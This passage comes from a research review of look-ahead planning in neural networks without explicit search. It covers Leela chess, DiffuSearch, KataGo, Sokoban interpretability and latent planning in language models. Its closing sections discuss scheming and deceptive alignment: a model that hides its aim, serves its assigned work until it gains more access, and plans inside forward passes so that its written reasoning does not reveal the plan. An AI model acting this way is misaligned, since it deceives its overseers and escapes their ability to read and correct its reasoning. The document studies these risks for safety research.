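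The researchers attribute the loss of strength to the positions in the training set. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to play as though a winning tactic were always available, and so sacrifice material when there isn't one. That seems likely, but the team did not report what went wrong in the lost games. Counting the unsound sacrifices in those games would be an easy way to check.

Another version, with a very strong entropy bonus and fixed randomness, still solved 83.1% of the 10,000-puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. An older convolutional Leela policy solves about as many of these puzzles but is roughly 300 Elo stronger than this version. Presumably the bonus flattened the small differences between quiet moves, which decide many games but few puzzles.

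Finding tactics and playing whole games well are therefore separate abilities, and training can improve one while badly damaging the other. The smaller differences among the other self-play versions are weaker evidence, because those versions' ratings mostly fall within each other's margins of error.

### Predicting the future position by position

Leela's training never directly rewards the network for representing what comes next. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffuSearch, a method that does so by training a network to output a future line along with its move.

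The standard version predicts four plies and the three positions between them. It uses *discrete diffusion*, a method that starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds:

1. The program gives the network the current position, followed by blanks for the future moves and positions.
2. The network fills in every blank at once.
3. The program keeps the entries with the highest probabilities and blanks out the rest.
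4. It repeats this for 20 rounds, keeping more entries each time, and then plays the first move of the line.

Every entry can influence every other, so a predicted position three plies ahead can change the choice of the first move. During training, the network learns to fill in blanked-out parts of lines in which Stockfish chose the moves for both sides.

Ye and colleagues compared DiffuSearch with networks of the same basic design, all trained on positions from the same 100,000 games.

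| Agent | Elo | Puzzles solved | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, one pass | 1467 | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| The same with 100 rounds of tree search | 1469 | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| One evaluation per legal move | 1521 | 24.3% | 39.8% |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5% | 48.7% |

The gain over the plain policy is large, but the win over tree search is less significant because the search was weak. It added only 2 Elo here, while 400 rounds of search added 566 to Leela in DeepMind's tournament. It relied on a value network that reached only 1078 Elo when playing by itself, so its evaluations were poor. All these networks are also small, with about 7 million parameters, and BT4's policy solves far more of the same puzzles in a single pass.

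Some of the team's control experiments suggest that finding good lines explains little of the gain. The team used a smaller training set of 10,000 games, changed what the network had to predict, and measured how often its first move matched Stockfish's.

| What the network predicts besides its move | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.1% |
| Random moves and unrelated random positions | 22.7% |
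| Stockfish's later moves, without positions | 15.1% |
| Random later moves and the positions they lead to | 39.5% |
| Stockfish's later moves and the positions they lead to | 41.3% |

Random continuations produced 17.4 of the 19.2 points gained, even though they carry almost no information about whether a sacrifice works. The network may benefit mainly from learning how moves change the board, or from representing the position just after its own move, as one-ply value play does. But these figures cover ordinary moves, and good continuations could matter more for deep sacrifices. Repeating the comparison on puzzles would test this.

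The predicted positions seem to affect the first move. When Ye and colleagues trained a network to write the same line strictly in order, so that it had to choose its move before writing the rest, its move matched Stockfish's only 27.4% of the time. The predicted lines are still unreliable. With the smaller training set, about half of the moves predicted for the fourth ply were illegal, though the predicted positions became much more accurate with more data.

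Ye and colleagues also show two hard puzzles in which DiffuSearch gives up a rook for a larger gain and the plain policy chooses a wrong move. In one, the policy plays for immediate mate and misses a counterattack by the enemy queen. The team picked these puzzles, so the examples do not show how often the method finds sacrifices.

DiffuSearch runs its network 20 times before moving, writing out a line of future play that it can revise, so it is not searchless in the strict sense. Ye and colleagues call the method "implicit search" because it uses no tree and no separate value network. Its results show that writing out future play can help a small network, but not how much a network can foresee in one forward pass.

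### Policies trained on pleasant surprises

The Go program KataGo has an extra output, the *optimistic policy*, whose training seems well suited to sacrifices. It learns from the same search results as the ordinary policy, but mostly from positions where the game soon went better than the network predicted. The release notes that introduced it, *Better models and search and training, many improvements*, describe it as "biased to look more for unexpectedly good moves".

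KataGo's documentation gives the weight of each training position as

w = min(1, S(3(z_value − 1.5)) + S(3(z_score − 1.5)))

S is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. z_value measures how far the player's winning prospects over roughly the next six turns exceeded the network's prediction, divided by the error the network expected. z_score does the same for the margin of victory in points. If both match the prediction, the position gets a weight of about 0.02. If the winning prospects exceed the prediction by 2.5 times the expected error and the margin matches it, the weight is about 0.96. A sound sacrifice that the network underestimated would get a high weight if the payoff came soon enough.

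Using this output for both players during search makes KataGo about 40 to 90 Elo stronger. The developers do not know exactly why, but suggest that it directs the search towards tactics that the network alone would miss. Search can then reject the tactics that fail. A program without search cannot check them this way, so the same optimism could lead it to play more unsound sacrifices. As of June 2023, the developers had kept the optimistic policy out of self-play because they did not know what would happen if its bias fed back into training.

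Leela's BT3 and BT4 networks can also have an optimistic output. The Leela Chess Zero team used BT4's optimistic output in its 2024 test on hard puzzles. Puzzle solutions are often surprising, so the test probably favoured this output. The team published no comparison with BT4's ordinary policy on the same puzzles, and no games between the two without search.

Both projects also train the network to predict a *soft* copy of the search's visit counts, which gives more weight to unlikely moves. In KataGo's example, a move with 3% of the visits gets about 14% in the soft copy. The Leela version in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) uses the same amount of softening. With the ordinary target, the network is penalized only slightly for failing to distinguish a sacrifice with 3% of the visits from a move with almost none, and the soft target increases that penalty. KataGo's developers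 report that adding the soft target greatly speeds up the policy's learning.

KataGo's training also repeats positions more often when the search result differs greatly from the policy. Its developers count this among their larger training improvements. The puzzles Leela forgot are too rare in training to change the policy much, and repeating such positions addresses this. Retraining Leela on ordinary games mixed with extra copies of those positions might recover more sacrifices without the loss of strength that came from training on puzzles alone.

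## Planning inside networks for Sokoban and Go

Leela's policy network learned by imitating a tree search, so its look-ahead may partly be a copy of that search. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban can be used to test whether look-ahead arises without search. Researchers have trained Sokoban networks purely by trial and error, with no search during training or play, and found that the networks internally represent routes for the boxes up to about 50 steps before the pushes happen.

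### Pushes that cannot be undone

In Sokoban, the player steers a worker around a small warehouse and must get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The worker cannot pull boxes or push two at once, which makes many pushes irreversible. A box in a corner can never be moved again, and a box in a corridor may block the way to everything behind it. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight playable area.

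Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave their networks 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used the same rewards. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, set the step penalty at 0.1, so ten extra steps cancel the reward for pushing one box onto a target.

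Some solutions therefore lose points before they earn any. If a box on a target blocks the only way to another box, the worker has to push it off, which loses 1 point, and may not be able to return it until much later. In other levels, an easy push earns 1 point immediately but closes a passage that the worker still needs. The network then has to weigh a small gain now against a larger one later, although turning down the point is not a sacrifice in the chess sense, because the worker gives up nothing it already has.

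Training also favours quick gains. Bush's and Taufeeque's teams both discounted rewards by 3% for each step of delay, so the 10 points for finishing count as 4.0 from 30 steps away and 2.2 from 50 steps away.

### A network that computes several times before each move

The network that Guez and colleagues designed is recurrent. It keeps a grid with a set of numbers for each square of the warehouse. Three layers update the grid in turn, and the network runs them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. It then keeps the grid for the next move, whereas Leela's network starts afresh every turn. By the time the Sokoban network chooses its fifth move, it has run 45 layers since first seeing the level.

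The training is *model-free*, meaning that the network gets no simulator in which to try out moves. It also gets no examples from an expert or a search. It plays levels, and training compares the rewards that follow a move with the network's own value estimate. If the rewards are higher, the move becomes more likely. In the later studies, each comparison covers at most 20 steps of play and uses the value output to estimate the rewards after that. Information about a payoff 50 steps away therefore has to reach the first move in stages, much as in the twelve-ply chess example.

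Guez and colleagues compared their network with several others on standard levels that it had not seen in training.

| Network | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, three layers run three times | 80% | 99% |
| Deep convolutional network (ResNet), not recurrent | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Network with a built-in simulator of future moves | 21% | 84% |

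The recurrent network learned much faster and did better than a network designed to imagine future moves. But the ordinary ResNet also solved 96% of these levels, so solving them is weak evidence of planning.

Two further tests are more informative. The recurrent network's solve rate fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave it more time to compute. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting. Guez and colleagues conclude that their network has many characteristics of a planning algorithm, and they consider the benefit from extra time an essential one. But they define planning by behaviour, so their conclusion does not establish what the network computes while it waits.

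Tree search still solved more of the hardest levels. A nine-layer version of the network, with each layer run once per move, solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small recurrent network solved 94% but took ten hours.

### A map of where the boxes will go

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network by training probes on its stored numbers. For each square, one probe predicts whether the worker will push a box off it later in the level, and if so in which direction. A second predicts the direction from which the worker will next step onto the square. The only input to each probe is the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square.

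These probes did far better than probes that read the same part of the board itself. That is a weak baseline, because a single square contains no information about distant boxes or targets. The predicted pushes are more convincing when drawn on the board, where they usually form routes from particular boxes to particular targets.

The network's plan appears to be more like a map with an arrow on each square than a list of moves. Each arrow shows where a box should go from that square, but not when. Probes of the network that could read the whole grid predicted the worker's action a fixed number of steps ahead, from one to ten, only slightly better than probes given the board.

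Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own copy of the network, using difficult levels. The probe for box pushes correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. This figure is not comparable to the five to seven plies found in Leela, because many of the 50 steps are walking or pushing a box straight along a corridor, so they contain far fewer real decisions. The researchers also left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

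Both teams changed the map to check that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the worker had a short and a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which a box had a short and a long route to a target. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the desired move to the first square of the long route.

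In the last layer, this intervention made the worker take the long path and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, and made it push the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The method was less reliable in the first layer, where it redirected the box in 56.2% of cases, compared with 31.5% for random directions.

Jenner's team had not managed the equivalent in chess, where their interventions could make Leela abandon a move but not play a particular alternative. But the Sokoban result comes partly from closing the short route, since the interventions worked less well without the "never" signal, especially for the worker's own path.

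Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels, changing the stored direction for a box and checking whether the next action changed to match. This worked in 49.3% of cases on average. The rate was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions took effect without obviously trapping the box. The network often resisted pushes that would trap a box. When the researchers stopped interfering partway through a poor route, it usually formed and followed a better plan.

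### Extra computation makes the network less greedy

The plan takes time to form. Bush and colleagues made the worker wait for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation, and the map predicted the network's later behaviour better as the rounds went by. The plan can therefore be incomplete when the network has to make its first move, and an early mistake may be impossible to undo.

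Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of these mistakes are greedy. They looked at levels that the network solves after six steps of waiting but fails without them. When the network did not wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, but it placed that box later when given the extra time. Across all medium-difficulty levels, six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%, and waiting more than sixteen steps slightly reduced the gain.

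Bush and colleagues designed levels that isolate this kind of choice. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target immediately earns 1 point but seals the corridor, so the level can never be finished. The worker must first push the near box out of the way. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and recorded how long the network had to wait before it solved at least half of them.

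| Corridor length in squares | Steps of waiting needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each extra step of waiting lets the network handle about four more squares of corridor. Without waiting, it failed every level with the longest corridors, and the examples show that it needs the time to revise its plan. At first the map shows the worker pushing the near box onto the target. A route then grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the plan for the near box changes once that route reaches the entrance.

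This is probably the clearest case in any of these networks of a distant consequence overriding an immediate gain. A simple rule such as "do not block corridors" does not easily explain it, because the network would not need more time to apply that rule to a longer corridor. In a separate set of 200 similar levels, the network solved most when it waited and none when it did not. Bush and colleagues could also get the network to solve levels of this kind without waiting by writing the missing part of the plan into its stored numbers.

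In these failures, the Sokoban network takes the immediate reward because it acts before the rest of the plan has reached the relevant square. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, late layers override a correct sacrifice.

### Walking in circles

The network sometimes gains time to plan without outside help. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the worker occasionally walked in a circle without touching a box. This looks wasteful because each step lowers the score by 0.1 points. They recorded 13,702 such circles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

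The researchers argue that training encourages this pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan. A six-step circle lowers the score by 0.6 points. Ignoring discounting and the rewards for single boxes, the circle raises the expected score if it increases the chance of earning the final 10 points by more than six percentage points. Pacing is therefore a small sacrifice for a later gain, although it gives up time rather than material.

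Several measurements support this explanation. On hard levels, the map of box pushes was less accurate when a circle began (an F1 score of 51%) than at the same point in other levels (68%). F1 combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of real pushes that the probe finds. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Making the worker wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the worker then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

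They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a lower penalty. Standing still then replaced much of the circling, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same. This experiment is less decisive, since a network that wandered for no useful reason would also learn to waste time in whichever way carried the lower penalty.

The evidence supports the idea that pacing helps the network, but it doesn't show that the network represents a decision to wait. A probe trained to detect whether the worker was walking in a circle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. Perhaps no push gets a strong enough signal while the plan is incomplete, and the worker wanders until one does. Training could reinforce that behaviour without any separate mechanism for deciding how long to think.

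### How the network stores and extends a path

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the network from the 2024 study without using probes and explains how the map forms. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square. Taking the same number from every square gives a *channel*, a picture of the whole board, and the network has 96 channels.

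The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 store parts of future paths. Twenty of these each record box pushes in one direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Ten do the same for the worker's moves, and 29 combine several directions.

To test these labels, the team erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Directly changing the box channels redirected the next action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the earlier team's 82.5% with probes.

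Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps ten to fifty. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions, which a map with one arrow per square can't represent. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, then passes it to the short-term channel.

The network builds paths with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values of its neighbours. The process has four parts:

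1. Kernels that read the board mark the first squares of possible paths, next to the boxes and next to the targets.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow from an earlier junction.
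4. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

In one large level, for example, a path grows upwards from the target, turns right at a wall and runs into another wall. Negative values travel back to the junction, and the path restarts in another direction and meets the one coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the path did not retreat, and the network's final route went straight through the wall. When they repeated this kind of test on 512 levels, removing the negative value kept the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

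The kernels also explain why the plan can reach only so far. The network was trained on ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls. The 2024 study had adapted it to larger boards and found that it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however long it waited. The later study found that the signal fades as a path gets longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 sustained the signal, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 by 25.

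Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and kernels. The explanation does not yet cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the worker by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search, in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They could not find a separate value for each plan. The waiting time a level required also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined.

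The 2025 results make the network's computation look more like search. The network extends alternative routes at the same time, drops those that hit an obstacle, and keeps one of the rest. This is closer to comparing several lines than anything researchers have shown in Leela. But each of these routes is for a single box, and nobody has found the network comparing complete solutions for all four boxes.

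The network seems to favour whichever route joins up first with a strong signal, and it does not choose between routes by length. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. Paths normally grow at a steady speed, so the shorter route usually joins up first, and the network's choices are nearly the same as if it were minimising steps.

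Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They treat the path values as a learned measure of how good each push is, and note that this measure omits the step penalty used in training. Their evidence for an internal planning process is strong, but whether competition between paths counts as pursuing a goal depends more on the definition than on any further fact about the network.

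The process also fails in ways that a full search would not. In one level from the 2024 study, the worker keeps trying to push two different boxes onto the same target. Each route is reasonable by itself, but the network never settles on which box goes on which target.

### Ladders in Go

The *ladder* in Go resembles a Sokoban route more than a chess combination. The attacker leaves a group of stones with only one free neighbouring point, so it faces capture on the next move. The defender extends the group by one stone, which gives it two free points, and the attacker fills one of them. These moves repeat in a diagonal zigzag across the board. The defender loses the whole group if the zigzag reaches the edge, but if it meets another of the defender's stones first, the group usually escapes and the attacker's stones are left badly scattered.

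Each diagonal step takes four plies, so a ladder that crosses fifteen diagonals lasts about sixty plies. The first move can therefore be excellent or disastrous depending on one stone on the far side of the board. But the moves in between are almost all forced and repeat the same pattern, so a player has only one line to follow.

A network could follow that line without representing sixty separate moves. Convolutional Go networks usually pass information one point per layer, including diagonally, so fifteen layers would be enough to carry a signal from the distant stone to the start of the chase. A kernel like those in the Sokoban network could extend a "capture" signal along the diagonal and reverse it at a defending stone. This is a conjecture, but it fits the fact that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in training, because such a relay is of little use until many layers pass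 the signal on reliably.

The distant stone makes the idea easy to test on a network without search. Researchers could add or remove the stone at increasing distances and measure how much the probability of starting the ladder changes. They could then patch the activations at points along the diagonal, layer by layer, to see whether the signal travels along the path of the chase. If the effect faded beyond a certain distance, as the Sokoban paths do, that would suggest a similar relay. Even a clear positive result would be weak evidence about Go in general, because most fights have several plausible replies at every turn.

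### What makes Sokoban easier than chess

Recurrence gives the Sokoban network time to plan, but it may not be essential for long plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory and must work everything out again at each step. A probe on all its layers still predicted box pushes 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, so a single forward pass can contain a long plan, at least in this game. The ResNet had more than twice as many weights as the recurrent network, but its plans were less often right, and it solved 59.4% of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent network.

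Sokoban's lack of an opponent probably matters more. Two partial Sokoban routes that meet form a complete one, whereas a chess combination also has to work against every reply. The Sokoban kernels pass signals along a path about whether it is good or bad, but they have no counterpart to this check because no opponent can choose the worst branch.

Sokoban's walls also never move, and each push shifts one box by one square, so kernels that cover only neighbouring squares can represent the effects of every move. In chess, moving one piece can open a line for a rook on the other side of the board. Bush and colleagues tested how a Sokoban network handles a change in its surroundings by removing a wall partway through five levels to create a better route. The network kept its old plan in two of them.

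Finally, Sokoban's targets are visible from the start, so the network can plan backwards from them. Bush and colleagues point out that this makes the game unusually well suited to planning both forwards and backwards. A chess player does not know in advance which mating position to aim for, and most games offer many such positions or none. If Leela works backwards from a mate, it must first recognise which square or pattern to start from.

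These differences make it unlikely that Leela contains the same mechanism. The Sokoban studies still show that a network can learn to look ahead from rewards alone, without a search to imitate. They also trace how an obstacle at the far end of a path changes the first push, but nobody has yet done the same for how a bad outcome at the end of a line changes Leela's first move.

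## What the results imply for language models that act without written planning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which lets people see what a model is about to do. This works only if the text contains the reasoning that matters. An AI system with a hidden aim would probably have to make sacrifices now for later gains, for instance by doing its assigned work well until it had more access. If it could make that trade inside a forward pass, much as Leela's policy gives up a knight for a mate, it would not need to write that reasoning down. Pursuing a hidden aim in this way is usually called *scheming*. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give scheming as a reason to study planning that a model never writes down.

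### Networks that learn to optimise

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the general concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap usefully keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the optimising.

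"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the term mesa-optimizer, which Taufeeque and colleagues apply to their Sokoban network. A mesa-optimizer's objective would be whatever happened to work in training. In the paper's example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. In the most worrying case, which the paper calls *deceptive alignment*, the network makes a sacrifice for a later gain by serving the training objective only as a means to a different objective of its own.

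Chess is one of their main examples. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options, and assume that training has P bits to spend on a task with N different situations. Training can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of optimisation itself whenever it runs. It divides the rest among the situations, so each one receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that training has 10,000 bits of optimization power, that giving a network x bits of its own search uses x² of them, and that the rest is divided evenly among the situations the network must handle. With 10 situations, the best design gets 5 of its roughly 1,002 bits per situation from the network's own search. With 100 situations, it gets 50 of 125. The more varied the task, the greater the advantage of a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that a network trained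 to play chess well without an outside search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

The evidence since then supports this only in part. Policy networks without search play at master strength or better in fast games, and Leela's network represents some future moves, but nobody has found a search tree inside it. The formula assumes that every situation needs its own policy. Chess positions share many patterns, so a rule learned in one position helps in thousands of others, and heuristics work better than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also expected memory to favour learned optimisation because it gives a network more time to compute. That prediction has more support, since the clearest internal planning so far is in the recurrent Sokoban networks.

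Jenner and colleagues suggest using Leela to study these risks on a small scale. They also warn that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The most direct evidence from a language model came in 2025, when researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, as others later did with BT4. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

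When they then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger "was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In the couplet where they compared positions, the intervention worked only at the line break.

The Anthropic researchers thus replaced one represented future with another, which Jenner's team had not managed in chess. But the Anthropic researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

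### Mixed results from open models

Later studies used stricter definitions of planning and models that anyone can download. Hanna and Ameisen require both *forward planning*, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and *backward planning*, in which the same representation also changes the preceding words so that they lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly requires a feature that both encodes a future word and influences the words leading to it. Backward planning is the closer parallel to a chess sacrifice, where a later move has to affect the present one.

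Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. All five models did well on cases that needed "a", but only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The two smallest always chose "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and made "an" more likely. Switching such features off hurt performance on the "an" cases, and multiplying them by five often corrected the models' mistakes. Doing the same to random features did not help.

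The model has to write "an" instead of its usual "a" to fit a later word. This resembles a very small sacrifice, but the payoff is only one word away.

The same models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen describe a model in which the rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Near the end of that line, the model retrieves the sound from the end of the first line and uses it to choose a word. When they replaced the features for one sound with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not lead up to it. With the new sound still injected, the models produced the new rhyme about as often when continuing the original line as when continuing the line they had written under the intervention.

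Maar and colleagues were more positive, calling implicit planning universal after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model toward a different rhyme, they averaged its activations over lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at one point near the end of the first line. In one case, this changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did about as well on altered lines as on unaltered ones.

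The intervention works at different positions in different models, which helps to explain the disagreement. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced activations in three families of models, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing them at the line break produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, doing so had almost no effect at any layer, while replacing them at the last word worked throughout. Maar and colleagues likewise found a large effect at the line break only in two Gemma models.

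Most of these models therefore seem to keep attending to the word they have to rhyme with. Changing that word's activations is then a little like changing the first line, and the second line may adjust to the new sound as the model writes it, even if the model has not planned its final word. Gemma-3-27B is more likely to plan early, since Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the first line's last word to the line break.

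Probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest model of every family, including the two where replacing those activations had almost no effect. Size alone does not explain why only Gemma-3-27B used this information, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

All of these tests cover short distances. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. The studies show some preparation for a later word, but they do not test sacrifice, because the models gave up nothing to reach that word.

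### Longer problems without written reasoning

Another approach is to measure how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately, without first writing out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*, or CoT). Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, from December 2025, did this with fairly easy maths problems. Greenblatt estimated how long people need for problems that a model gets right 50% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, the best models of late 2026 would reach about nine minutes.

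Models that can write and use tools have been improving faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) applies the same kind of measure, mainly to software and research tasks, and finds that it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That is nearly sevenfold growth a year, compared with about 2.5-fold for answers without written reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a growing share of what models can do depends on text that people can read.

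The 3.5 minutes measures difficulty for people, as a Lichess puzzle rating does, and should not be taken as a planning horizon. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take a person, and much of that time may go on arithmetic that a network does in parallel or has partly memorized. Human working time is therefore a poor guide to how many steps the network computes.

The number of layers limits those steps more directly. A language model can pass internal results from one word to the next, but a result from a given layer can feed only into higher layers at later words. To start again from the bottom layer, the model has to write something down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this into a measure, roughly the longest chain of computation that does not pass through ordinary text. Words count as ordinary text only if the model learned their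 meaning from natural language or similar material, such as code, and developers have not added new symbols. A model that passed itself vectors of numbers instead of words would have a much greater opaque depth, even with the same number of layers.

Extra text can help even when it contains no reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came before the answer. The added numbers give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no more layers. The Sokoban network also did better with extra time, but its recurrence let it use that time to compute more steps in a row.

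### Reasons to expect similar foresight in language models

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Llama-3.1-70B has more than 600 times as many parameters. If 15 layers can represent a move two or four plies ahead, large language models probably have the capacity to do something similar. Unlike Leela's network, a language model can also attend to its own earlier activations, so a plan formed at a line break remains available throughout the next line.

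Developers can train a language model to give immediately an answer that it first reached through long written reasoning, much as Leela's training distilled a search. With enough of this training, the model could learn to look ahead without writing out its reasoning. But the parallel is incomplete, because when developers reward a model for correct answers at the end of written reasoning, they also reinforce the writing, so the model has less need to do the same work internally.

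Reinforcement learning could also encourage hidden planning because the model learns from its own output and has to continue from its mistakes. In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it wrongly expects "a", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake affects only one prediction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained with reinforcement learning may face more pressure to plan, which would make their Qwen-3 results a poor guide to models with much more of it. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained further to follow instructions than in versions without that training. This fits the suggestion, although such training usually involves more than reinforcement learning.

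### Reasons for doubt

Chess has exact rules. A rook on h4 always attacks along the same lines, so a network can learn the consequences of a move once and reuse them everywhere. The consequences of an email or a change to a company's software depend on people and systems that a language model cannot see. Leela's network also receives the whole board as input, whereas a language model often has to guess at the state of the world. Errors in those guesses would build up with every step.

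Leela's training was also unusually favourable to planning. All of its parameters serve one game, and every game it trained on ended in a clear result. A language model divides its capacity among a huge number of tasks, many without a clear measure of success. Hanna and Ameisen think this produces separate planning abilities for separate tasks, starting with the common and simple ones. Their models could plan for "an accountant" without planning a couplet, and Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions relied on different circuits. A network with many such narrow mechanisms might not be able to plan for an unfamiliar purpose.

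The strongest reason for doubt is that some payoffs never occur in training. Stored judgement can support a chess sacrifice with a distant payoff only because training games reached similar payoffs. If a model had a hidden aim that it could achieve only after training, training would include no such results. The model could not learn to judge that particular payoff in the same way, so it would have to work out the value of waiting, either in its forward passes or in its writing.

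Language models may learn something about delayed payoff from human text, because it is full of people who wait, bargain and hide their intentions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to reason about people's goals could use the same mechanisms to pursue goals of its own. A language model might then apply a general lesson about patience to a new situation. The chess and Sokoban results don't test this, because those networks learned only from their own games.

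Researchers could test whether a language model plans for delayed payoffs without writing by using a simple text game in which a player can give up points now for a larger gain later. They would train the model on some kinds of delayed payoff, then test it on others without letting it write any reasoning. If it made the right sacrifices for the new payoffs, and replacing its representation of the later gain changed its first choice, this behavior would be much closer to the safety concern than planning a rhyme is.

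### Ability, tendency and aim

Scheming would require the ability to foresee a delayed payoff, a tendency to act on that foresight, and a goal that waiting would serve. Game networks provide good evidence about the ability, because a single forward pass in them can represent a later move and use it to choose the current one, at least in a narrow domain after extensive training.

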